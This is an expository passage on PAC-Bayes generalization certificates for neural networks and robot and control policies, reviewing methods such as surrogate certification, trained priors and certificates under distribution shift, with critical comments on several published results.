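Users who train a normal distribution Q over a model's weights may prefer to deploy its mean w̄. If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality gives l(w̄) ≤ l(Q), so the certificate for Q also holds unchanged for w̄. For neural networks, the loss isn't convex in the weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights can produce a useless network.

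*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* gives the exact cost of moving to the mean. It starts from the 2016 bound for unbounded losses by Alquier and colleagues, with λ and Ψ(λ,m) as before. The result is

l(w̄) ≤ l̂(w̄,S) + Ω + ( D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ,m) ) / λ

Ω = ( l(w̄) − l(Q) ) − ( l̂(w̄,S) − l̂(Q,S) )

Each bracket in Ω is a Jensen gap, the loss at the mean minus the mean loss, so Ω is the gap on new data minus the gap on the sample. Ω can be small even if moving to the mean changes the loss a lot, as long as the change is similar on both. For example, in linear regression with squared error, noise of variance σ² in each weight adds σ²|x|² to the expected loss on an example. Ω is then σ² times the difference between the sample average of |x|² and its true average.

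We can't compute Ω directly because it involves true risks. For a posterior with standard deviation σ in each weight and a mean of length at most R, the paper limits it to

(2cRσ/√m)·√( β²J + ℓ²H ) + 8σ²B·√( 2 ln(8/δ)/m )

Here ℓ limits how fast the loss changes as the model's outputs change, and β limits how fast that slope changes. On the training inputs, J measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and H measures how sharply that response curves. B is such that the Jensen gap on any example is at most σ²B. The PAC-Bayes part of the bound must use δ/2 so that both limits hold simultaneously.

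A small σ reduces this penalty but raises the divergence when the mean is far from the centre of the prior. Both parts of the penalty shrink as 1/√m if the other quantities stay fixed, whereas, according to the paper, an earlier margin method for neural networks leaves a term that never disappears. Another advantage is that the bound can use the same loss as training. However, the theorem doesn't cover error rates directly, because they aren't smooth, and it gives no numerical value for the constant c.

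### Certifying a model through a surrogate

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the deployed model as it is and certify a simpler one, called a surrogate. If the deployed model errs on an example, either the surrogate also errs or the two models disagree. Therefore

true error of the deployed model ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

Estimating the disagreement requires extra examples but not their labels. Suppose the surrogate has a certificate of 0.03 and the two models disagree on 100 of 10,000 unlabelled emails that were not used in training either model. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.012 on the true disagreement rate with 95% confidence, so the deployed model's certificate is 0.042. If the surrogate's certificate also has a failure probability of 0.05, the combined failure probability is at most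 0.10.

The method works for any deployed model, however its developers trained it. Bazinet and colleagues tested it on a network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR10), with test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%. They held out 20% of the data available for training to measure disagreement. At 99% confidence, the upper limits on the deployed networks' error rates were:

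| How they certified the surrogate | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressing the model | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn, which trains on a small selected subset | 3.9% | 57.1% |

An earlier bound that applies directly to the deployed networks gave 86.6% and 90.6%, close to the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The PAC-Bayes surrogates were stochastic networks that started from weights trained on part of the data, so their divergences were only 4.7 and 1.6 nats. For the photographs, the surrogate's own certificate was 14.0%, and disagreement accounted for the rest of the 28.1%.

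The best results came from surrogates certified by an ordinary test on unused data. If the examples held out to measure disagreement have labels, testing the deployed model on them is simpler and gives a tighter bound. With about 9,000 photographs and an error rate of 5.8%, that bound would be about 6.4%. The surrogate method is therefore mainly useful when the spare data are unlabelled.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained compressed surrogates to imitate the models on roughly 2.8 million reviews without their labels. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, the certificates were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT2, compared with test losses of 0.012 and 0.010. The GPT2 certificate is not far below the maximum. The disagreement bound can also be useful without a certificate for the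 surrogate. When the team stored each language model's weights with only 4 bits per number, the bound guaranteed that the best versions had error rates within about 2 percentage points of the originals.

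## Computing a certificate for a neural network

Computing the Gibbs posterior exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so practitioners usually substitute a Gaussian distribution and adjust its mean and variances by gradient descent. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach to certify networks with far more weights than training examples.

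### The procedure

1. Fix the prior P, a normal distribution with centre w₀ and the same variance λ for every weight. Dziugaite and Roy set w₀ to the random weights from which training starts.
2. Train an ordinary network. Its weights w become the initial centre of the posterior Q, which has a separate variance sᵢ for each weight.
3. Adjust w and all the sᵢ by gradient descent on the bound. At each step, add fresh noise of variance sᵢ to each weight, then compute the gradient of the noisy network's loss plus the divergence penalty.
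4. Draw many networks from the final Q and average their error rates on the training set.
5. Raise that average slightly, because the number of draws is limited.
6. Compute D(Q‖P) and apply the kl inverse.

Step 3 requires a substitute for the error rate, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every predicted label unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy use the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never below the 0–1 loss. For problems with more than two classes, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues use cross-entropy in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). To keep it bounded, they treat any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001 and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

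The stand-in only guides the search. Steps 4 to 6 use the actual error rate, so poor optimisation makes the certificate looser but does not invalidate it.

The prior variance λ also affects the result, and no single value suits every problem. After seeing the data, Dziugaite and Roy choose λ from a fixed list of values, 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, and account for the choice with a union bound. At λ = e^(−6), the union bound adds about 12 nats to the complexity term, which is negligible next to the thousands of nats that the weights add.

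### The divergence between two Gaussians

For these distributions the divergence has an exact formula:

D(Q‖P) = |w − w₀|²/(2λ) + ½ Σ ( sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) )

The first term depends on how far the centre has moved, and the sum depends on how much the variances have changed. Moving one weight by ten prior standard deviations adds 50 nats to the KL divergence. Shrinking its variance to a hundredth of the prior's adds only 1.8 nats, because the sum grows logarithmically as a variance shrinks. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can keep the prior's variance without adding to the sum, whereas the centre has to move to wherever the network fits the data. The first term therefore tends to be larger, provided most variances stay close to λ. But halving the variance of all 471,000 weights in one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks would add about 45,000 nats.

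The choice of w₀ matters for the same reason. If the prior were centred at zero with λ = e^(−6), the value from which Dziugaite and Roy start their optimisation, the same network's random starting weights would contribute nearly 120,000 nats to the KL divergence before any training. With 55,000 examples, the certificate would then be at least 0.88. Centring the prior on the starting weights removes this contribution.

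Dziugaite and Roy explain the improvement through symmetry. Every trained network has a huge number of equivalent copies, which differ only in the order of their hidden units (the units between input and output). The random start largely determines which copy training reaches, and centring the prior there takes advantage of this. In principle, a learner could instead keep the prior at zero and spread Q over all the copies. For 600 hidden units, however, this would reduce the divergence by at most ln(600!) ≈ 3,200 nats and make it intractable to compute.

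### Paying for the sampling error

The training risk l̂(Q,S) is an average over infinitely many networks, so the learner estimates it from n draws. Let l̂ₙ be the average training error of the drawn networks. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl( l̂ₙ ‖ l̂(Q,S) ) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/n

Write kl⁻¹(q,b) for the kl inverse at training risk q and budget b. Applying it twice, first to the draws and then to the data, gives the certificate:

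l(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( l̂ₙ, ln(2/δ′)/n ), ( D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) )/m )

Either step can fail, so the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. Both teams use δ = 0.025, δ′ = 0.01 and 150,000 draws, for a confidence of 96.5%. If the drawn networks have an average training error of 0.027, the sampling correction adds about 0.001. With 1,000 draws it would add 0.020. More computing time can make this correction as small as the user likes, but reducing the rest of the gap requires more data or a smaller divergence.

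### From two hidden units to millions of weights

The sampling correction comes from Langford and Caruana's 2001 paper *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, which certified networks with only two hidden units. They trained an ordinary network, then found how much noise in each weight lowered training accuracy by a set amount. They then rescaled all the noise together so that the total loss of accuracy was no larger than that amount, which was 5 percentage points on an artificial problem with 100 examples and 1 point on census data with 200 examples.

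Langford and Caruana published their results only as curves. The certificates were below 1, while the best available bound for an ordinary network was roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger. On the census data, the noise typically raised the true error by only about half a percentage point.

Testing weights one at a time doesn't work for large networks. Almost any single weight can take a lot of noise without affecting the predictions, so the test can't show which weights matter more. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used gradient descent to adjust all the variances together. Their networks classified handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9, using 55,000 images from the MNIST dataset.

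| Network | Weights | Divergence (nats) | Training risk | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | vacuous | 0.503 |

The errors are for the noisy networks. Without the noise, the first network had a test error of 0.018. The certificates are around five or six times the test error, so they are poor estimates of the networks' error. They do show that the networks have learned something, which earlier bounds could not do for networks of this size. The divergence in the first row is about 0.01 nats per weight, whereas storing each weight at 32 bits would take 22 nats.

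The kl inverse accounts for part of this success. Dziugaite and Roy minimised the square-root form of the bound, but certifying the first network with that form would have given a looser bound of about 0.245.

The random-label experiment shows that the certificate depends on more than the network's size. Ordinary training reduced the training error to 0.007 even though there was nothing to learn. Keeping the noisy network's training error near 0.11 required a divergence about 40 times as large as with true labels. Dziugaite and Roy hypothesize that gradient descent finds good solutions only where a large surrounding region of weights works nearly as well. Such a region allows a wide Q and hence a small divergence.

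### A better training objective

The square-root bound is loose at low error rates, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried minimising tighter ones. Write b for (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. One of their objectives is

( √( l̂(Q,S) + b/2 ) + √( b/2 ) )²

with the capped cross-entropy as the loss. This is the value of Thiemann and colleagues' bound at the best λ. It comes from the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which is tighter than Pinsker's whenever p is below 1/4.

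On the full ten-digit MNIST task, with 60,000 training images and a prior centred on random weights, the new objective gave a convolutional network a certificate of 0.217 and a test error of 0.051. The square-root objective gave 0.228 and 0.087. The new objective therefore reduced the test error much more than it reduced the certificate.

Training with either objective still loses some accuracy by keeping Q close to the prior. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues multiplied the divergence penalty by a small constant during training, the test error fell from 0.051 to 0.031, but the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282. The best penalty weight therefore depends on whether the user wants a lower test error or a lower certificate.

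### Training the prior on part of the data

A better prior gives a much larger improvement. The learner splits the sample into two parts, trains a network on the first and centres the prior on its weights. The bound then uses only the second part.

This is valid because the prior P does not depend on the second part. Given the first part, P is fixed, and the remaining examples are an i.i.d. sample to which the theorem applies. The posterior may depend on all the data, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train it on every example. But the training risk in the certificate must come from the second part alone, and m must be the size of that part.

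Giving half the data to the prior doubles the weight of each nat of divergence in the bound, so it helps only if the divergence falls by more than half (ignoring the logarithmic term). For the convolutional network, the divergence fell from about 6,200 nats to fewer than ten. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report the following results with their new objective on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

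| Task and network | Prior | Examples left for the bound | Certificate | Test error | Test error of the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random | 60,000 | 0.316 | 0.092 | 0.879 |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on 50% | 30,000 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, convolutional | random | 60,000 | 0.217 | 0.051 | 0.948 |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on 50% | 30,000 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
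| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 70% | 15,000 | 0.181 | 0.146 | 0.149 |

The certificates for trained priors appear to be slightly too low. They match the formula if m is the size of the full training set, but not if m is the number of examples left for the bound. Recomputing them with the smaller m from the published training risks and divergences gives about 0.032, 0.017 and 0.21. The search over settings that change the prior also needs a union bound. The MNIST search covered 210 possible priors, which adds ln 210 ≈ 5.3 nats and raises the convolutional network's certificate by less than 0.001. With both corrections, trained priors still reduce the MNIST certificates roughly tenfold.

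Other teams have also used trained priors. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* centred Q on the weights found by ordinary training, so the centre could not be moved to lower the bound. Its MNIST certificate was 0.11, compared with 0.46 for the best previously published bound. More recently, Bazinet and colleagues used a trained prior to obtain a 14% certificate for their CIFAR-10 surrogate.

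### Where the learning happens

The last column of the table supports the objection that all the useful learning took place before the PAC-Bayes bound was applied. The convolutional network's trained prior already had a test error of 0.0104, the same as the posterior's. An ordinary test of the prior's own network on the other 30,000 images would have given a tighter error bound of about 0.012.

One reply is that the posterior can keep learning from the examples that certify it, whereas a test set has to be kept out of training. On CIFAR-10 this helped a little. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues minimised Thiemann and colleagues' bound, the test error of a nine-layer network whose prior used half the data fell from 0.252 to 0.231. But the extra learning made the guarantee worse. The certificate for that posterior was 0.373, compared with 0.290 for the square-root objective, which left the test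 error at about 0.254.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* shows that a data-dependent prior can be necessary even when the true data distribution is known. For a bound that is linear in the divergence, the best prior that ignores the sample is the learner's posterior averaged over all possible samples. The paper constructs a problem in which even this prior gives a vacuous bound.

The problem has 100 examples, a few informative features and many pure-noise features. The learner passes through the data once, adding each example to the weights with a step size of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. The noise in the earliest examples therefore has a lasting effect on the weights, and a prior fixed in advance cannot account for it. The first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance in the final weights that comes from noise in the data. Letting the prior depend on those 24 examples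 lowers the bound from above 1 to about 0.15.

This example counters the objection that a trained prior merely hides a test set inside the bound. The early training data make the posterior predictable, which is different from making it accurate. But the example is artificial, and the MNIST results above still fit the objection better than this reply.

### Using the prior's data twice

Splitting the data also wastes information. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, point out that the bound has no term for the number of examples used to train the prior, whether ten or ten thousand. If the learner updates the prior in several stages, only the size of the last batch enters the bound. In some earlier experiments, leaving the prior untrained and using all the data for the bound did better than training the prior on part of the data.

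Their solution is to split the risk instead of giving up the data:

l(Q) = ( l(Q) − γ·l(P) ) + γ·l(P)

Here P is the trained prior and γ is a number, such as 1/2, that the user must choose without looking at the second part of the data. The bound on the bracket uses the second part, with D(Q‖P) as the penalty. To bound the last term, Wu and colleagues treat P as a posterior relative to an earlier, untrained prior P₀. A posterior may depend on the data used to certify it, so the bound on l(P) can use the whole sample, including the examples that trained P.

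The bound on l(P) includes D(P‖P₀), so the distance from an untrained prior increases the final bound again. Multiplying by γ reduces this increase, and further stages reduce it more. With five stages and γ = 1/2 throughout, the bound on the first trained distribution contributes only 1/16 of its value to the final bound.

The method helps most when Q and P tend to err on the same examples, because the difference in the bracket then varies little. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains that an ordinary kl bound can't take advantage of this low variance because it doesn't account for variance. Wu and colleagues instead break the difference into a few yes-or-no events and apply a kl bound to each. They report that their certificates were significantly better than those of earlier methods.

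### An attempt without modifying the network

All these certificates apply to noisy networks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) aimed to certify trained networks as they are. They tested 30 image classifiers with up to 645 million weights, all trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. For a large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, their best upper bound on the true error was 30.0%.

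Than and Phan's bound adds a penalty to the network's training error. They divide the input space into 200 regions, chosen without using the training set, and the number of training images in each region determines the penalty. The penalty does not depend on the network, and with randomly chosen regions it is 36.65 percentage points for each of the 30 networks. The bound has no prior, posterior or divergence, so it is not a PAC-Bayes bound.

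A theorem of this form can't hold for trained networks in general. A model could store every training image with its label and give a wrong answer for every other image. Its training error would be zero, so the theorem would limit its true error to about 37%, but its true error would be essentially 100%. The proof mistakenly treats the training images as independent draws even after fixing the trained model, as if the model had been chosen before the data.

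## Robot and control policies in new environments

A robot policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. After watching a robot cross a thousand cluttered rooms, its designers may still not know how often it will crash in new ones. This is the same kind of problem as predicting a spam filter's error rate on new email, and *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) uses the same theorem for both. The paper extends a 2018 conference paper by Majumdar and Maxwell Goldstein.

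### A whole run as one example

The method translates each part of the spam problem into robotics:

| Spam filtering | Robot control |
|---|---|
| Email | Environment |
| Filter | Policy |
| Predicted label | Trajectory that the policy produces in the environment |
| Error | Cost of the whole trajectory |

The environment includes everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as the positions of obstacles, gusts of wind or the shape of an object to grasp. The loss is a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the robot hits anything within five seconds and 0 otherwise. The training risk l̂(Q,S) is the average loss, over m training environments, of policies drawn from Q, and l(Q) is their expected loss in a new environment. The kl form of the bound holds with no change to its proof.

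Each step of a run depends on the earlier ones. For example, a swerve in the first second changes what the sensor detects in the next. The bound still holds because its proof uses only the final cost of each run. For a fixed policy, each of the m environments gives one cost, and these costs are independent if the environments are drawn independently from one distribution. The robot can have nonlinear dynamics and use cameras as sensors.

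Each run counts as one example, however many steps it contains. A single very long run therefore gives a sample size of m = 1, and learning from it requires the methods for dependent data that researchers have developed for reinforcement learning.

Requiring the environments to be independent is a restriction in practice. Suppose a team makes 1,000 training rooms by rearranging the furniture in 100 floor plans, and the robot will later work in buildings with other floor plans. The effective sample size may be much closer to 100 than to 1,000. In the obstacle experiment described below, the certificate is 0.121 with 1,000 environments and 0.178 with 100.

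Anyone can score a new spam filter on stored emails, but a recording of one robot policy's run doesn't show what another policy would have done in the same environment. The learner therefore needs a simulator or a way to repeat physical trials in the same environments. Majumdar and colleagues consider physical trials feasible for tasks such as grasping, where a failure is not dangerous.

Some randomness, such as sensor noise, may vary between runs in the same environment. The paper treats this noise as an extra part of the randomly drawn policy. The noise has the same distribution under P and Q and is independent of the policy's own parameters, so it adds nothing to D(Q‖P). The learner only needs to be able to simulate it.

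### Choosing among a finite set of policies

With a finite set of policies, the learner first runs every policy in every training environment and records the costs. It then looks for the posterior that minimises

l̂(Q,S) + √( (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

The square root can create several local minima, as the example with two spam filters showed. Majumdar and colleagues avoid them by fixing the value of the square root at some number a. The problem is then to minimise the average cost, which is linear in the weights of Q, subject to

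D(Q‖P) ≤ 2ma² − ln(2√m/δ)

This is a relative entropy program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves to its global minimum. The learner solves it for about 100 values of a between 0 and 1 and keeps the posterior with the lowest total. Each solution is a Gibbs distribution, so this amounts to trying many values of β. Finally, the learner replaces the square root with the kl inverse, which gives a tighter certificate.

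The team tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along 20 rays, and the policy steers away from nearby obstacles. The 50 candidate policies differ in how strongly they react to obstacles at different angles. A run lasts five seconds and has a loss of 1 if the robot collides. With 1,000 environments and a uniform prior, the certificate was 0.121 at 99% confidence, which guarantees that at least 87.9% of runs are expected to avoid a collision. In 100,000 fresh environments, 91.2% of runs did.

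For a set this small, however, randomising brings no benefit. The PAC-Bayes complexity term adds the divergence from a uniform prior over 50 policies, which is at most ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats, to ln(2√m/δ), which is 8.75 nats for 1,000 environments. If the learner instead picked the policy with the fewest collisions, the corresponding term in the kl version of the Occam bound would be only ln(50/δ) ≈ 8.52 nats. That policy's collision rate in training is also no higher than the average under any posterior, so its certificate would be at least as good as the best PAC-Bayes certificate. It would also apply to one fixed policy, as safety-critical work usually requires. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for deterministic policies to future work, and suggest majority votes, stability bounds and sample-compression bounds, the family that includes Pick-To-Learn.

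### Neural and other continuous policies

PAC-Bayes is more useful for policies with real-valued parameters, where the Occam bound is vacuous. The second algorithm closely follows Dziugaite and Roy's procedure for image classifiers, but at each step of gradient descent it runs one randomly drawn policy in the training environments instead of scoring a noisy network on labelled images.

The search again needs a smooth substitute for a cost of 0 or 1. For the wheeled robot, the substitute decreases as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run increases. With ten free parameters and only 100 environments, the richer, continuous set of policies had a looser certificate than the finite set (0.224 compared with 0.178). The continuous policy did slightly better in practice, with 92.5% of fresh runs free of collisions, compared with 91.3%.

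The most demanding experiment used a simulated robot arm that picks up objects from a table. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs processes a depth image of the object, and three more layers, whose weights the learner draws from Q, choose where to place the gripper and how to turn it. The prior favours grasps near the object's centre. To build a smooth cost, the team tried 750 grasps on each training object and selected a successful one that tolerated the largest error in the gripper's angle. The training cost was the distance between that grasp and the network's choice, but the certificate used the real criterion, whether the arm lifted the object more than two centimetres.

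With 2,000 training objects from the ShapeNet database, the certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%. On 1,000 new objects, the policy succeeded 82.0% of the time. A network with the same design, trained without the divergence penalty, succeeded about 78% of the time. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced overfitting, although the four-point difference is only about two standard errors.

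Much of the gap between the certified success rate of 70.6% and the 82.0% observed in the test probably comes from too little computing, because the team drew only 1,000 policies to estimate the failure rate in training. If about 18% of grasps failed in training, as they did in the test, allowing for the small number of draws raises that figure to 23% before the bound accounts for the limited number of objects. With 30,000 draws, as for the wheeled robot, the certified bound on the failure rate would have been about 25% instead of 29.4%.

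| Task | Training environments | Policies | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 100 | 50 candidates | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Wheeled robot | 1,000 | 50 candidates | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Wheeled robot | 10,000 | 50 candidates | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Wheeled robot | 100 | 10 real parameters | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping arm | 2,000 | neural network | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 100 candidates | 88.6% | 18 of 20 trials |

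All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence over the draw of the training environments. They bound the average failure rate across environments, not the risk in any particular one. A drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% may crash in about one environment in nine, and the certificate doesn't identify which ones.

### From simulation to a real drone

The drone in the last row weighs 75 grams and flew through a netted area at two metres per second. The team measured how it responds to steering commands, built a simulator from those measurements, and chose the posterior using 1,000 simulated environments. The real drone then avoided the obstacles and landed safely in 18 of 20 trials. It had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what an onboard depth sensor would have measured.

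The certificate applies to the simulator. It covers the real drone only if simulated runs have the same costs as real flights would and the physical obstacle courses come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The trials are consistent with both assumptions but test them weakly. On their own, 18 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 72%, with 95% confidence.

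A certificate is also least useful for simulated environments, because the team could generate 100,000 new ones and measure the success rate directly. The bound is more useful when environments are scarce, as detailed scans of real homes are, and a good prior then matters more too. Majumdar and colleagues suggest building the prior from a physics model or by imitation learning from a human expert. The guarantee would remain valid as long as the demonstrations did not come from the environments used to certify the policy.

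### When the new environments are different

A robot may work in environments that differ from those it was trained in. Majumdar and colleagues extend the guarantee to any test distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most a known number ρ. This divergence compares distributions over environments, whereas D(Q‖P) compares distributions over policies.

Write l′(Q) for the expected cost under the test distribution. By the data processing inequality, turning environments into costs can't increase a divergence, so

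kl( l′(Q) ‖ l(Q) ) ≤ ρ

The ordinary kl inverse first gives an upper limit p on l(Q). The new certificate is then the largest p′ for which kl(p′‖p) ≤ ρ. To choose the posterior, the learner minimises a looser bound based on the change-of-measure inequality, which here replaces an average over training environments with an average over test environments.

In the experiment, only the obstacles' radii changed between training and test. Narrow cylinders were more common in the training environments, while all radii between 0.1 and 1.1 metres were equally likely in the test environments. The average radius grew by 0.11 metres, and the divergence was 0.0819 nats, which is large enough for an event with a 10% chance in training to have a 24% chance in the test.

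| Training environments | Certificate with no shift | Certificate allowing for the shift | Measured cost after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.238 | 0.080 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.080 |

The allowance for the shift more than doubles each certificate, while the measured cost rose only by about half, from roughly 0.055 without the shift to 0.081 with it. The certificate grows more partly because it covers the worst distribution within the limit, not just the one in the test. More data can't remove the allowance. Even if the policy's expected cost on the training distribution were known to be exactly 0.055, the certificate would still be about 0.17. Training on 500 environments from the shifted distribution gave a certificate of 0.170, which was better than the certificate from 10,000 environments from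 the original distribution.

Using the extension requires knowing ρ, which the team could calculate because they had written both distributions. In the field, ρ is a judgement about how much the world might change, because the training environments alone contain no information about future ones. The KL divergence is infinite if the robot can meet anything that was impossible in training, such as an obstacle wider than any that training could have produced. The guarantee may therefore still hold after a large change in how often familiar features appear, but it no longer applies if even a small new feature is added.

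### Quadratic costs and the mean controller

A collision cost is bounded, but control engineers usually penalise the squares of errors and of control effort, which have no upper limit. If an aircraft drifts twice as far from its course, the penalty for that error quadruples. One solution, used in earlier work on nonlinear control, is to squash the cost into a bounded range, but a terrible controller then gets almost the same cost as a bad one.

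In *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, Herceg (2026) keeps the quadratic cost. The system is known, and its next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and control input, plus a random disturbance. Each data point is the whole sequence of disturbances during one run. The disturbances must be normally distributed and may be correlated within a run, but the runs must be independent.

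The unbounded cost causes less trouble than one might expect, because a certificate fails only when the sample makes a controller look too cheap. A cost can't fall below zero, so for any λ ≥ 0 the quantity e^(λ(true risk − observed cost)) can't exceed e^(λ × true risk), and its mean is finite. Normally distributed disturbances then give an exact formula for this mean, and a simple upper limit on it leads to

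l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + 2√( V(D(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1) )

This form assumes that the average trajectory is zero. V measures how strongly the controllers in Q amplify disturbances. It is the average, under Q, of the sum of squared entries in the covariance matrix of the weighted states and inputs. A controller that turns small gusts into large movements therefore gets a larger penalty, even if it did well on the sample.

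Engineers want to install one controller that behaves the same way every time, so the paper certifies the mean of Q. This requires a suitable choice of coordinates, because the cost isn't convex in the usual controller parameters. Herceg uses System Level Synthesis, which describes a controller by how the whole system responds to disturbances. In these coordinates, every choice of parameters corresponds to a controller that can be built, and the cost is a convex quadratic function of the parameters.

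Jensen's inequality would transfer the certificate from Q to its mean. Herceg improves on this by also evaluating the training cost at the mean, which replaces l̂(Q,S) with a smaller number. This adds the difference between two Jensen gaps to the bound, which is the term Ω from the earlier discussion of the posterior mean. For a quadratic cost, Ω depends only on the spread of Q and on how far the sample covariance of the disturbances is from the true covariance.

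Neither V nor Ω is computable without the true covariance. Herceg replaces it with the sample covariance plus a safety margin, whose calculation requires a limit on the overall size of the disturbances. The experiment used a double integrator, a standard test system in which a force pushes a mass along a line, with runs of ten steps and 110 free parameters. These are averages over 20 repetitions:

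| Training runs | Cost with no penalty | Cost with a standard penalty | Cost of the PAC-Bayes mean | Certificate | Certificate with the true covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164.01 | 4.96 | 3.22 | 97.51 | 10.52 |
| 40 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.24 | 22.57 | 6.73 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 11.19 | 5.52 |
| 400 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 5.68 | 4.36 |

The costs are for 5,000 new runs. The standard penalty is ridge regularisation, which discourages large parameters. With ten runs, the PAC-Bayes controller was already almost as good as with 400, but its certificate was 30 times its actual cost. Most of that gap came from uncertainty about the covariance.

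The experiment probably favours the method, because the true disturbances were independent and equally strong in every direction, and the safety margin also adds equal variance in every direction. With very little data, the margin dominates the estimate and moves it towards the true covariance. That would explain why, with ten runs, the method did slightly better than a version given the true covariance (3.22 against 3.28). Correlated disturbances would be a harder test.

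It is also unclear how much PAC-Bayes contributes to the certificate. When the disturbances have mean zero, a controller's true cost is a known linear function of their covariance. A bound on the error in the estimated covariance therefore bounds the true cost of every controller, without a prior or posterior. The computable certificate already relies on such a bound, so this simpler guarantee is its natural benchmark.

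### Systems with unknown dynamics

Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*, drop the assumption that the dynamics are known. They consider linear systems whose parameters vary slightly and at random from unit to unit, like motors from the same production line. They seek one distribution over controllers that works well on average for new units. To do this, they use the reduction from *PAC-Bayes Control*, treating each unit and its noise as an environment. The learner doesn't need to estimate the parameters, only to observe the costs of test runs for each candidate controller.

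The bound for a finite set of controllers is

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + λB²/(8m) + ( D(Q‖P) + ln(k/δ) )/λ

where m is the number of runs per controller. The user fixes k possible values of λ in advance, and the bound holds for all of them that lie below a certain threshold. B limits how much the cost can vary between runs. To calculate it, the user must know limits on every system parameter and on the noise, so the dynamics are not completely unknown.

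The published formula for B wrongly treats the largest entry of a matrix as an upper limit on how much the matrix can scale a vector's length. For example, a two-by-two matrix filled with 0.3 multiplies the length of some vectors by 0.6. When the formula's limit on growth per step is below 1, B also levels off as runs get longer, while the variance of the total cost keeps rising. The theorem therefore needs a larger constant before it can certify long runs.

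For systems that may be unstable, B grows exponentially with the length of the run. In one experiment the entries range from −2 to 2, and with 20 steps B would exceed 10^20. Luo and colleagues instead train with an estimate based on the observed spread of costs, which they found works better. This is a legitimate way to choose Q, but a certificate must still use a proven constant.

The experiments are better evidence about the learning method than about the guarantee. In one experiment, the team fixed the system so that they could compute the best possible controller, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, from its true parameters. With 25 candidate controllers and ten training runs for each, the learned distribution over them had nearly the same expected cost as the LQG controller. The prior's expected cost was several orders of magnitude higher for long runs. This shows that the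 method can find good controllers in a small set that contains some.

In another experiment, with a continuous set of controllers, learning reduced the expected cost from about 1,270 to between 6 and 9. The bound used δ = 0.5 for the sample and 0.25 for the random draws of controllers, so it is only guaranteed to hold with probability at least 25%. The measured improvement therefore matters more than the bound. In a third experiment, with mild dynamics and δ = 0.05, the measured cost stayed below the bound for every sample size between 10 and 100 runs per controller.

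### Learning a model from a system under control

Engineers often need a model of a system before they can design a better controller for it. An unstable system, such as a drone, can't run without a controller, so engineers can only collect data from it under feedback. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to model such systems.

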